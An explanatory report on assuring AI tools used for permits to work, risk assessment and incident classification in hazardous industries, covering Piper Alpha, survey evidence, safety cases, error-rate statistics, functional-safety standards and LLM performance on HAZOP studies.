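# AI in industrial permit, risk-assessment and incident-classification decisions: safety assurance, explanation and stated decision logic

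## Permits, risk assessments and incident reports, and where AI enters them

Hazardous industries such as oil and gas, chemicals, mining and construction control dangerous work through written decisions. Before a risky job starts, someone assesses what could go wrong and someone signs a permit that lets the crew begin. After an accident or a near miss, someone writes a report and assigns the event a category, which largely determines how closely the company investigates it. Companies have begun to use artificial intelligence for parts of this work, often large language models, which are trained on text and produce text in reply to a prompt (some also accept images).

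The most serious errors here are false approvals, which are decisions or recommendations to let work proceed when it should have been refused or referred. A false approval can kill the crew, whereas wrongly blocking a job delays them by a few hours. A company that wants to use AI for these decisions therefore has to show that the system is safe enough, and it is not obvious how to do this for a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect. One proposed answer is a stated decision logic, meaning that the conditions, thresholds and order of precedence that settle a decision are written down beforehand and actually used to make it. Whether a system needs one depends a good deal on the type of decision and how much of it the software takes over.

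### From request to cancellation

A permit to work is a written authorisation for named people to do a specified hazardous job at a stated place and time, under stated precautions. A central British text on permits is *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (HSG250, 2005), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's regulator for workplace health and safety. HSE wrote it mainly for the petroleum, chemical and allied industries and based the advice on paper forms, with some allowance for electronic ones.

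Most jobs do not need a permit, because ordinary instructions are enough. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* gives examples of work that may need one: hot work such as welding, entry into vessels, cutting into pipes that carry hazardous substances, and anything that requires electrical or mechanical isolation.

The process starts with a request in which someone, such as a maintenance supervisor, specifies the job's equipment, location, tools and duration. The description needs to be precise because "repair pump" could mean tightening a bolt or cutting a pipe open. The supervisor and the people who run the plant then list the hazards the job creates (sparks, a heavy lift) and those already present there (flammable vapour, pressure, another crew overhead), and choose precautions against them.

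Isolation means separating equipment from its sources of energy or hazardous material before work, and proving the separation. For a pump, a technician switches off and locks the electrical supply, closes and locks the valves on either side, drains the pump and checks that no pressure remains. If a leaking valve could kill someone, the site may require a solid plate bolted into the pipe, or two closed valves with an open vent between them.

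For work with sparks or flames, somebody also tests the air for flammable gas. A portable detector shows the gas concentration as a percentage of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration at which the gas will burn in air. A reading of zero means only that the detector found no gas at that place and moment. A change of wind or an opened valve can change the reading within minutes.

The form then goes to the issuing authority, the person with the competence and responsibility to authorise a permit. The law also has requirements about who may do this. The issuing authority should look at the work site and at other permits open nearby, because simultaneous operations (jobs done near each other at the same time) may be dangerous together even if each is safe alone. If satisfied, the issuing authority signs the form, and the crew sign it to show that they understand the risks and precautions.

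If the job runs past the end of the shift, the outgoing team suspends or extends the permit, leaves the equipment in a safe state and tells the incoming team what is unfinished. When the work is complete, the crew hand the equipment back, the operators inspect it, technicians remove the isolations and the issuing authority cancels the permit. No one should return the equipment to normal service until all these steps are finished.

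HSE's *Permit to Work Systems*, written for the people who assess safety reports from chemical sites, lists ways this process can lead to a major accident. They include using the wrong type of permit, giving wrong information about the job, failing to recognise the hazards of the place, welding in an area that the site keeps free of ignition sources, failing to isolate or drain the plant, and handing the plant back in an unsafe condition. Few of these would show on a neatly completed form. One of HSE's key principles is that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe.

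### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Explosions and fire destroyed it on the night of 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. Most of the physical evidence had sunk, so his account of the first explosion is only the most likely one.

*Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) describes the sequence of events. The platform had two pumps, A and B, for injecting condensate (a liquid, mainly propane, that separates from the gas) into the oil export line. Pump A was out of service for maintenance on its motor coupling under one permit. Under another, fitters had removed the pump's pressure relief valve and had almost certainly covered the opening with a blind flange (a blank metal plate). Nobody had tested the flange for leaks. Both jobs were unfinished, and both permits remained suspended overnight.

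At about 21:45 pump B stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew that pump A was down for maintenance that had not begun, but they did not know about the valve, so bringing pump A back into service looked reasonable. Condensate escaped from the flange, perhaps as little as 30 kg in thirty seconds, and exploded at about 22:00.

A permit recorded the valve work that should have stopped the operators. But according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an American engineering body's summary of Cullen's report, neither permit referred to the other. The shift handover covered the pump but not the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve work. The two summaries differ over where the permits were. Macleod and Richardson put the suspended permits in the safety office, where staff filed them by trade and not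 by location, while the Center thinks one was probably in the control room and the other in the safety office. In either case, an operator had no easy way to find out everything about pump A. Looking at the pump would not have helped, because the valve's place was one floor above it.

Staff had often broken the permit procedure before that night. Occidental, the operating company, required maintenance and operations staff to meet, inspect the site and sign off permits together. But both groups were busy at the change of shift, and maintenance staff got used to signing the form and leaving it behind. The Center for Chemical Process Safety reports that signatures and gas-test results were often missing. Cullen's inquiry asked whether the procedure was adequate, whether people followed it, whether they were adequately trained and whether anyone monitored it. According to Macleod and Richardson,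 the answer to all four questions was no.

Occidental had already had a warning in September 1987, when a contract rigger died on the platform in an accident that exposed weaknesses in the permit system and shift handover. In Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, the energy secretary John Wakeham confirms that the permit system had broken down in that accident and that Occidental was fined. Little changed afterwards. Managers heard of no problems from the lead safety operator, who monitored the permits, and assumed there were none. Cullen later made 106 recommendations. The principal one was that each operator should submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its installation is safe. He also wanted operators to audit whether their staff followed the safety management system.

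A program that checked pump A's permit for empty fields could well have passed it, because the hazard was recorded on another form. A program that searched all suspended permits for anything connected with pump A might have found the valve, if someone had recorded which pump it protected. Neither program would have revealed that people were signing off work they had not inspected. An AI tool that fills every field with fluent text could also make omissions harder to notice. When a gas-test result was missing on Piper Alpha, it left a blank that an attentive reader could see.

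### Risk assessment, HAZOP and incident classification

A permit should be based on a risk assessment, and HSE warns against treating the permit as a replacement for one. Risk assessment means identifying what could cause harm, rating its likelihood and severity, and choosing controls. Many companies do the rating with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, often on scales of one to five. A fire judged unlikely (2) but capable of killing several people (5) scores 2 × 5 = 10. The company's own rules determine what happens at that score. For example, the job may go ahead, need more controls, or be referred to a senior manager. If an extra precaution reduces the likelihood to 1, the score falls to 5, which may be low enough for the supervisor to accept. The company uses the matrix to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and how senior the person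 who accepts it must be.

A HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is a structured team review of what could cause a process to deviate from its design and what would follow. The team divides the plant drawings into sections and examines each by combining guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", with properties such as flow, pressure and temperature. For "reverse flow" in a pipe between a pump and a tank, the team asks whether liquid could run back from the tank, what might cause that, what would happen next and which safeguards exist. The team records the causes, consequences and safeguards in a table, with actions for the engineers. The study supports decisions about design and operating procedures, usually long before anyone asks for a permit.

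A HAZOP team can spend an afternoon on one pipe, and several engineers would have a chance to catch a bad suggestion from a language model. Permits, by contrast, tend to bunch at the start of a shift, and HSE advises smoothing out the work or providing more people to authorise it. A tool meant to save time is most attractive during that rush, when people have the least time to check its output.

Incident classification happens after an event is reported, when a company assigns it to categories such as type, cause, actual severity and potential severity. Actual and potential severity can differ widely. A spanner that falls thirty metres and lands beside a worker has hurt nobody but could have killed. Companies use the classification to decide how deeply to investigate, whom to notify and where to spend money on prevention. A wrong category causes no immediate injury, but it may hide a warning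 and leave the danger unrecognised when the next permit is issued. A correct category does not guarantee improvement either. The severity of the 1987 death was unmistakable, yet the permit system stayed much as it was.

### Extracting, drafting, recommending, deciding

Software can take on four roles in any of these processes: extracting facts, drafting text, recommending a decision, and deciding. Much confusion comes from treating these roles alike. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of all four for HSE, although it does not divide them this way. The researchers worked from written descriptions by companies and HSE staff and did not test the products, so the examples below are claims about what the software does.

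Extracting means pulling facts out of existing material, such as the time of a gas test or the body part injured in an accident. Reported uses include language models that pick out hazards and risk factors from old accident reports, and systems that turn live video of a site into searchable text.

Drafting is a much larger group. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is used to write risk assessments, method statements (step-by-step descriptions of how a crew will do a job), safety policies and training material. Some respondents also mentioned using it to help generate hazard and operability (HAZOP) studies.

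A system recommends when its output points to one course of action and a person makes the choice. One company in the study runs software on its site cameras that detects missing protective equipment and traffic violations and flags risky behaviour to supervisors. They review the output, and the company does not automate disciplinary action. Another reported system warns workers not to operate a pipeline that is under maintenance, a warning similar to the one the night shift on Piper Alpha lacked.

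Some software already makes decisions that take effect without anyone's agreement, but mostly in the control of machines. Refuse lorries have systems that stop the bin lift from operating while a worker is in the danger zone. Other systems set the fill limits of process equipment as conditions change. Chambers and colleagues describe no software that issues a permit on its own.

A product's role depends on how people use it, so the role can change without anyone altering the product. A language model that drafts a risk assessment ending in "residual risk: low" has in effect made a recommendation, whatever the company calls it. If a busy issuing authority signs whatever appears on the screen, that recommendation has in effect become the decision. A vendor's label such as "assistant" or "decision support" is therefore a poor guide to the product's role, which depends on who could still stop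 the job after the software has produced its output and whether that person has the time and information to do so.

### How far industry has gone

The study by Chambers and colleagues provides useful but limited evidence of how common these uses are. It contains 247 cases from 14 sectors. Of these, 150 came from an anonymous industry survey between August and November 2024, and HSE staff supplied the rest from their own knowledge and contacts. The researchers excluded another 47 entries, including duplicates, complaints about AI and wish lists.

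Generating health and safety documents was the largest identifiable use, at 25.1% of cases (about 62). Analysing incidents accounted for 3.2% (about eight). The documents came from sectors with very different dangers, and chemicals and construction were both well represented.

These percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because an automated classifier produced them. It converted each description and each category definition into a list of numbers, then placed the description in the category with the most similar list, or in "Other" if none was similar enough. On a sample of 100 descriptions, it was right 87% of the time, give or take 6.6 points. Most errors came from descriptions that covered several uses. The team also sorted the descriptions into broader categories, but the two sets of results don't quite agree. Documents, incident analysis and training material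 add up to 33.6% in the detailed set, but the broad category that should contain all three holds only 25.9%. The share for documents can therefore only be stated as roughly a quarter.

Many respondents could not say what kind of AI they had. The team first put free-text boxes beside its fixed answers, and most of what people typed was "don't know" or "not sure", which the team then made formal options. Such answers make up 6 to 11% in the broad categories and 23.5% for computer vision (software that interprets camera images). Chambers and colleagues suggest that many buyers may not understand the technology in the products they buy. That is plausible, but the answers may also reflect who filled in the form, since someone who merely uses a camera system has little reason to know how it works, though a colleague might. If a system influences permits, somebody on the site would need to know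 how it works.

One entry in HSE's database describes a company that planned to extend its use of AI to inspections, permits and real-time hazard detection over the next three years. The company already used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to generate safety documents, with an accuracy that the respondent put at over 90%. The published entry does not explain how accuracy was measured or what counted as an error. Under "assurance", which the researchers define as the processes, practices and standards that keep an AI system safe, secure and robust, the entry has only "N/A". It lists two control measures: managers reviewed the documents, and the company used the tool only for low-risk tasks.

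The plan fits poorly with the control measures. The tool was acceptable because its tasks were low-risk, but sites use permits for work that is too dangerous for ordinary instructions. If the tool were used for permits, review by managers would be almost the only safeguard left. However, "N/A" might mean that the respondent skipped the point rather than that the company had done nothing, and the entry describes only a plan to use the tool this way. It is also a single entry, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

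The study cannot establish how typical these uses are. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn, with some help from e-bulletins and stakeholder organisations, and participation was voluntary. People with an AI project to describe are more likely to fill in a survey about AI than people without one. The researchers had no time to pilot the questions. They call the results indicative and say the sample does not represent all the industries HSE regulates. Most importantly, 25.1% is a share of reported uses, not the share of companies that write safety documents with AI.

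A survey by Astutis, a training provider, comes closer to measuring the rate of adoption. HSM's *AI over-reliance risk grows, warn safety experts* (2026) reports that only one in ten of the health and safety professionals surveyed said they actively used AI. Another 29% were at the pilot stage and 32% were considering it, while 73% expected AI to play a significant role in workplace safety within five years. A training company's survey is hardly a neutral sample either, but the two sets of results are compatible. Perhaps few safety professionals use AI regularly, and those who do may well use it to write documents. HSE's data are also two years old, and Chambers and colleagues expected parts of them to date quickly.

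### A permit for welding

This invented permit request shows what an AI system would have to assess. A crew has asked to weld 8 metres from a tank of flammable liquid, starting at 14:00. The form records a gas test result of zero from 06:00. The isolation field is filled in with "to be isolated before start". A second crew is due to open a drain line nearby at 15:00, under a separate permit.

The gas test on the welding permit will be eight hours old when the welding starts, and the isolation is still only planned, although every field is filled in and every entry may be true. An AI tool that extracts facts could correctly give the gas reading as zero but omit the time of the test. A drafting tool could shorten the isolation entry to "isolated before start", which records the planned isolation as if it had been done. A model that recommends or decides would also need the second crew's permit,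 which the welding form doesn't mention.

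## Safety assurance: what has to be shown before a system is relied on

Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence others can examine, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before relying on software to check something like the welding permit, a site manager would want to know how often it misses an old gas reading or a clash with another crew, and what happens on the site when it does. A sales demonstration on ten permits would not show either. Engineers have established methods for finding this out with ordinary software, but several of them work poorly for AI.

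### Verification, validation, tool qualification and safety cases

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means showing that it does what its intended use requires under the conditions of that use. For example, the specification for a permit checker might call for a warning whenever a gas test is more than two hours old. Engineers verify the checker by giving it permits with gas tests of various ages and checking that it warns only about those more than two hours old. The checker could pass verification and still fail validation, because two hours may be too long on a windy site, or crews may habitually enter the time they filled in the form instead of the time of the reading.

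Tool qualification applies to software that helps people build or check plant systems but is not itself part of them. It means showing that the tool is dependable enough that engineers need not recheck everything it produces. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, is a typical case, because a faulty one can put an error into an emergency shutdown system even if the system's designers made none. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has rules for such tools. Its current software part, IEC (2010), covers design tools, language translators, and testing and debugging tools. A language model that lists hazards for engineers raises the same problem. SafeTRANS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification*, written by the developers of one such tool, lists qualification and certification as open questions.

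A safety case is the structured argument that Cullen wanted for every offshore installation. It uses the results of verification, validation and tool qualification as evidence, and it must also explain why that evidence is enough. A software safety case does the same on a smaller scale.

### Why AI does not fit the usual argument

With conventional software, reviewers can trace each requirement through the design to the code that carries it out. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard, examines what happens to a safety argument based on this tracing when part of a system is AI. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, commissioned the study.

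Adelard's main point is that people turn to AI when they cannot write down the right output for every input. If they could, a conventional program would usually do. The training data therefore serves as the specification, and nobody can trace a requirement through it to a particular part of the model. To fix an error, engineers have to change the data or the model and retrain, rather than correct a line of code. Retraining also changes the model's behaviour on other inputs and may introduce new errors.

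Testing also provides weaker evidence for AI models than for conventional software. An ordinary alarm set for 10 bar that works correctly at 9.9 and 10.1 bar will almost certainly work at 5 and 15 bar. AI models can fail far from any obvious boundary, so success on two similar permits is weak evidence about a third. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, says that AI leaves a gap in showing compliance with conventional good practice, which engineers will have to close with other safety arguments.

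This is a judgement about engineering methods, and Adelard did not test any particular model. Conventional software may also be the wrong comparison for permits, because people now check them by hand and the issuing authority has no complete specification either. Adelard allows for this type of argument, because British nuclear operators have to show that risks are as low as is reasonably practicable, and an imperfect AI system might remove more risk than it adds.

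The study offers three claims a company could try to defend. It could claim that the rest of the system tolerates the AI's failures, so a wrong output causes no hazard. It could admit that a wrong output might cause a hazard but claim that people or other equipment would prevent it. Or it could claim that the remaining danger is worth accepting because the AI prevents greater ones. A safety case may use different claims for different hazards.

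### A safety case for a permit checker

A checker could read each hot-work request before the issuing authority does and attach a warning if it finds a problem. Adelard calls this the "advice" level of autonomy, in which the system recommends and a person decides.

The claim is that the site will issue fewer unsafe hot-work permits with the checker than without it. The operating limits are one site, hot work only, the current electronic form, English text, one fixed version of the model and live access to all open permits. If the list of open permits is unavailable, the checker must withhold its advice and tell the issuing authority why.

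The argument is that the issuing authority still inspects the site and examines every permit as before, and the checker can add a warning but cannot clear a permit. The checker can therefore make the site safer by catching something a person would have missed, and the site is no worse off if it misses something.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker finds faults that people miss | Results on unsafe permits that its developers have never seen, listed by type of hazard | It finds empty fields but not clashes between jobs |
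| Its misses leave the site no worse off | Records showing that issuing authorities visit as many jobs as before and still find faults the checker missed | They look less closely when no warning appears |
| It gives advice only within its limits | Tests with missing data, old forms and other types of permit | It comments on a vessel-entry permit as though it were hot work |
| The site is using the version that engineers tested | A record of every change to the model, its instructions and its data | The vendor updates the model without telling the site |

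The step about misses is the most likely to fail. Companies generally buy such a checker to save time, and the obvious way to do that is for the issuing authority to spend less time on permits without a warning. Once that happens, a miss can expose a crew to danger that the old routine would have prevented. The company would then need good evidence of how often the checker misses an unsafe permit.

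### Why accuracy is the wrong figure

Take an imaginary site that handles 20,000 permit requests a year, of which 200 are unsafe as submitted. A program that approves every one of them is right 19,800 times, so it is 99% accurate. It is also useless. Compare it with a checker that catches 95% of the unsafe permits and wrongly refuses 2% of the safe ones:

| Result over one year | Approves everything | Catches 95%, wrongly refuses 2% |
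|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe permits approved | 200 | 10 |
| Safe permits refused | 0 | 396 |
| Correct decisions | 19,800 | 19,594 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.0% |

The checker has the lower accuracy even though it lets through only a twentieth as many unsafe permits. Safe permits outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so a small change in how a system treats safe permits can affect its accuracy more than anything it does with unsafe ones. Accuracy also gives the same weight to an error that delays a crew as to one that leads to their deaths.

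Instead, let one false approval count as much as *w* wrongful refusals. Approving everything then has a harm score of 200*w*, while the checker has a score of 10*w* + 396. The checker does less harm when *w* exceeds 396 ÷ 190, or about 2.1, as it clearly should for work that can kill.

The weight is harder to set when the company adjusts the checker. Adelard points out that developers can tune many such systems towards the safer kind of error, for example by making a face-recognition gate deny entry more often. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of unsafe permits but refuses 10% of safe ones. It lets through 2 unsafe permits instead of 10, but wrongly refuses 1,980 safe ones instead of 396, so it is better only if *w* is above 198. A company might accept this for entry into a vessel that may contain toxic gas but reject it for a job where the worst likely outcome is a cut hand, a difference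 that a single weight for the whole site would hide.

Wrongful refusals can become a safety problem. Adelard warns that operators may come to ignore a system that raises many false alarms, including when it is right. At the original setting, the checker refuses 586 permits, of which 190 are unsafe, so about two in three refusals are mistaken. Vendors often quote precision, the share of refusals that are justified (here 32%), or recall, the share of unsafe permits the system catches (here 95%). A buyer needs both, as well as the number of errors.

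Even a recall of 95% can be misleading. Suppose that, of 200 unsafe permits, 190 have old gas tests or missing isolations and the other 10 clash with simultaneous operations nearby. A checker that catches the first 190 but misses every clash has a recall of 95%. The company should therefore report false approvals separately for each type of hazard, with their likely consequences.

### The rule of three

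A checker that has never missed an unsafe permit in testing might still miss the next one. A longer clean record is stronger evidence that the checker is reliable.

Suppose the checker misses a fraction *p* of unsafe permits. Its chance of catching any one of them is 1 − *p*, and its chance of catching *n* in a row, if the trials are independent, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A mediocre checker could manage this by luck. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would give such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

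(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/*n*.

If the checker caught 60 unsafe permits without a miss, that would support a claim that it misses fewer than 5%. The imaginary site produces that many in under four months. A full year's 200 unsafe permits, also without a miss, would lower that limit to 1.5%, but the checker could still wrongly approve up to three a year. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the site would need about 3,000 unsafe permits without a miss, which would take 15 years. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700 permits, or nearly 24 years.

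The calculation also assumes that nothing important changes during those years. If the vendor replaces the model, the company cannot simply add the new model's results to the old ones. Adelard expects almost any change to the data, the algorithm or the training process to require complete revalidation. Even if the model stays the same, new forms, contractors or equipment can make the old results less reliable as evidence.

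Treating the test cases as independent is also a generous assumption. If one contractor copies the same faulty isolation plan into fifty permits, catching all fifty is closer to one success than to fifty. A company that reports "3,000 permits tested" should also report how many of those permits were unsafe and how many different faults they contained, because 3,000 ordinary permits from this site would include only about thirty unsafe ones.

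### Where the test cases could come from

The quickest way to obtain 3,000 unsafe permits for testing is to write them. Engineers can take real forms and change the time of a gas test, remove an isolation or add a second crew nearby. They can also add hazards so rare that the site may never have had one. But the tests contain only faults that somebody thought of, worded as that person expects people to write. Adelard regards simulated data as useful for filling gaps in other data, but doubts that anyone could have much confidence in a model trained on it alone. A similar doubt applies to testing a model only on simulated data. If another language model writes the permits, it may also leave out the same faults that the checker misses.

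Adelard notes that a person generally has to label each test case or review the output, because no simple program can determine the right answer. At ten minutes each, 3,000 permits would take an experienced person 500 hours.

Past permits have authentic wording, including abbreviations and half-finished entries, but the archive rarely shows what the correct decision was. Most approved permits led to no accident, but some of those were unsafe and the crew was lucky. Requests that the issuing authority turned down in conversation may be missing from the archive. A permit also records the site as described by someone who may never have looked at it, as the signatures on Piper Alpha showed.

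Developers have to keep test permits separate from those they used to build the system, commonly by dividing one collection into a training set and a test set. According to Adelard, this can show that the model fits the data but will not reveal a deficiency that both sets share. For example, if the collection contains no permits for lifting work near live pipes, the test set cannot show how the system handles that work.

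Trial running, or shadow operation, avoids some of these difficulties. The checker processes live permits alongside the people who authorise them, but they do not see its output, so it cannot influence the work. Engineers compare the two sets of decisions afterwards. *Process safety in the era of AI* (Selvam, Raja and colleagues, 2026) recommends this as the first phase of deployment in the process industries, followed by an advisory phase and then controlled execution. It proposes measures including the reduction in risk, the response time and the cost of false alarms.

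A trial uses current forms and real working conditions, but the human decisions used to judge the checker can be wrong. Suppose issuing authorities at the imaginary site catch 180 of the 200 unsafe permits and never refuse a safe one. The other 20 are among the 19,820 permits they approve, about one in a thousand. If the checker approves those 20 too, the records will show the two agreeing and nobody will investigate. An independent inspector could examine a random sample of jobs that both approved, but would have to look at about a thousand to expect to find one unsafe permit. The inspector would also have to visit before work starts, because site conditions may have changed by the next day.

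Trial running also cannot show how issuing authorities will respond to the advice, because they never see it, and a larger sample would not change that. A company can learn this only in the advisory phase, when a mistake can affect real work. It makes sense to have a second person check the permits at the start of that phase, and to decide beforehand what results would end the phase.

### Counting on other safeguards

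If the checker cannot achieve a very low miss rate alone, the safety case has to rely on the people and equipment around it. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts four established methods for examining such arrangements. Chambers is a scientist at HSE, but the method does not represent HSE policy.

He adds several guide words for AI to the usual HAZOP ones, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" (a gradual loss of performance as conditions change). He also adapts three other methods. Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis lists and scores the ways each part can fail. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. Layer of protection analysis estimates how often an accident would happen despite all the safeguards.

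Chambers's example is a self-driving factory vehicle that uses cameras and laser sensors to avoid people and obstacles. His example of "misinterpretation" is the vehicle mistaking a reflective floor for open space. In the criticality analysis, the vehicle's failure to interpret its surroundings scores 9 for severity, 5 for frequency and 7 for difficulty of detection. Multiplied together, these give 315, the highest score of his four examples.

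In one scenario in the protection analysis, drift causes a navigation error once in ten years. Chambers lists four safeguards, each with an assumed probability of failing when needed: the vehicle's own anomaly detector (0.1), a remote human operator (0.1), a separate laser-based system (0.01) and an emergency stop button (0.1). Multiplying the error rate by these probabilities gives one collision in a million years, against a target of one in 100,000 years.

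The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Chambers warns that the anomaly detector may fail together with the main AI if developers trained both on similar data. If the detector is not counted, the estimate rises to one in 100,000 years, exactly the target. The remote override and the emergency stop both need an operator to notice the problem. If one person's inattention defeats both, they count as a single safeguard with a 0.1 chance of failure, and the estimate rises again to one in 10,000 years, ten times the target.

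The same arithmetic applies to permits. Suppose the checker misses 5% of the 200 unsafe permits a year and the issuing authority, working independently, would miss 10%. Together they let through 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 unsafe permit a year. But if the authority signs whatever the checker has passed, all 10 that the checker missed get through. That is still fewer than the 20 a careful authority missed alone in the earlier example, but far more than the 1 expected from independent checks. If the checker missed 20% and the authority still signed whatever it passed, 40 unsafe permits a year would get through, twice as many as before the company bought the checker.

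Chambers's guide words would suit a permit checker reasonably well. A team could ask about misinterpretation when "to be isolated" becomes "isolated", overconfidence when the checker approves a job without seeing the neighbouring permits, and drift when contractors start using new abbreviations. However, his worksheets are conceptual examples for one vehicle, and he considered only AI-related hazards. They show that engineers can fill in the adapted forms, but not that the method finds hazards a conventional study would miss. He calls the method an initial step, and warns that reassessments at fixed intervals or after particular events can miss risks that change over time. The safety case would therefore have to include monitoring after deployment.

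### What the functional-safety standards cover

Functional safety concerns equipment and other measures that must work correctly to keep a hazard under control, such as a system that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that do this. The current edition is the second, published in 2010. A third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), is in its final stages, and voting is listed to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

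The new edition applies the AI classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that gives guidance rather than requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the report's text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards are sufficient only when combined with additional methods. For Class III, no suitable methods were known when the report came out. Deep-learning models, which include large language models, are likely to fall into Class II or III.

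The report also sorts uses of AI into four levels. Level A is AI inside a safety system, level B is AI that helps develop one, level C is AI that can indirectly affect a safety function, and level D is AI kept separate enough to have no effect. A language model that helps write the code for a shutdown system would belong in level B, even if the model is never installed on the plant. For Class III technology, the report offers no adequate method at levels A, B or C.

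BSI, the British standards body, has published the draft scope of the third edition under the same title as IEC. The general part would cover Class I AI, but would cover Class II only in combination with further requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is still in preparation. *Artificial intelligence*, a listing by the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1, which will contain the requirements, as a project. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which will give examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A company buying a permit checker today therefore has no finished set of international requirements to cite for a Class II model.

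On an ordinary reading, software that only advises on permits probably falls outside both IEC 61508 and TR 5469. IEC 61508 applies to systems that carry out safety functions, meaning functions intended to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a particular hazardous event. A checker that displays "gas test out of date" does not do this by itself. TR 5469 excludes AI used to provide information for end users, which may be the closest description of such advice.

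There are arguments for treating the checker as part of a safety-related system. The draft of IEC 61508 recognises that a person can form part of such a system, although it does not cover the human role in detail. If a site removes another safeguard because it expects the issuing authority to act on the checker's warnings, the software is now part of how the site controls the hazard. The case is stronger if the software's approval also unlocks a valve or restores power to a pump, because its output then acts on the equipment.

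A false approval would be no less dangerous if the system fell outside the standard, and a company can still follow the same discipline voluntarily. It should also read vendors' certificates carefully. IEC 61508 grades the dependability of safety functions by safety integrity level, and the draft allows engineers to apply such a level to the hardware that runs AI of any class, including Class III. A hardware certificate would be evidence that the computer runs reliably, but not that the model can recognise an unsafe permit.

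## Hazard identification and risk rating: what counts as correct and how AI has performed

A company can count a permit checker's misses only if it knows which permits were unsafe. Anyone can identify an out-of-date gas test by comparing two times on the form, but hazard lists and risk ratings are harder to check. To test a model on them, researchers need a reference answer, which is the list or rating they treat as correct. They usually get it from experts, who can overlook hazards and often disagree.

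### Why the reference answer is uncertain

Accidents can reveal hazards missing from a list, but there is no way to prove that a list is complete. Suppose a team of engineers lists 20 hazards for a pump and a model lists 22, of which 16 match the team's. Measured against the team's list, the model has a recall of 80% (16 of 20) and a precision of 73% (16 of 22). If three of the model's six extra entries are real hazards that the team overlooked, there are at least 23 real hazards, of which the model found 19 and the team found 20. The model's precision is then 86% (19 of 22).

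The right rating also depends on the site. A leak of flammable vapour beside a busy control room could kill several people, while the same leak in an empty field might hurt nobody. Companies also define terms differently, so one may call an event "unlikely" if it happens once in ten years, and another if it happens once in a thousand years. A model given only a drawing of the equipment lacks some of the facts that determine the rating.

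*Benchmark risk analysis models* gives some evidence of how far human assessors differ. It describes an exercise that compared the risks calculated with five sets of tools available in the Netherlands. The results were mostly within a factor of ten of each other. Participants differed little over events covered by the standard Dutch handbooks, and more where the method was less established. On a risk matrix whose likelihood bands each cover a factor of ten, a tenfold difference would move an event by one band, which may decide whether a supervisor can accept the job or has to refer it.

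*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement between engineers more directly, using 3,000 hazard assessments from real engineering projects in the car industry. Two functional-safety engineers independently reviewed each assessment and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. In ordinary work, two engineers who each started from a blank form would probably agree less often, because these reviewers were checking answers from earlier workshops and had first gone through the definitions and difficult cases in a calibration phase.

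Errors in the reference answers also limit what a test can show. If one reference answer in ten is wrong, a model that is always right will score only 90%. A score of 88% would then be weak evidence of whether the model or the experts were more accurate, although a score of 40% would still mean the model was often wrong.

### Finding hazards

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's pipes, vessels, valves and instruments. Each model had to produce complete HAZOP worksheets from a standard prompt. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert-prepared worksheet, but the share of valid scenarios was only 19% to 37%.

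Both results can be true because similar wording can mean very different things. "Valve fails open, so pressure rises" and "valve fails closed, so pressure rises" differ by one word, but for a particular valve only one may be possible. A company that saw only the similarity scores could conclude that the models were nearly as good as the experts.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate of the four models, about 22 of those would be invalid, and the HAZOP team would have to find them. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedural, meaning they rely on people following instructions. A good HAZOP team would normally also consider relief valves and automatic shutdowns, which do not rely on people in the same way.

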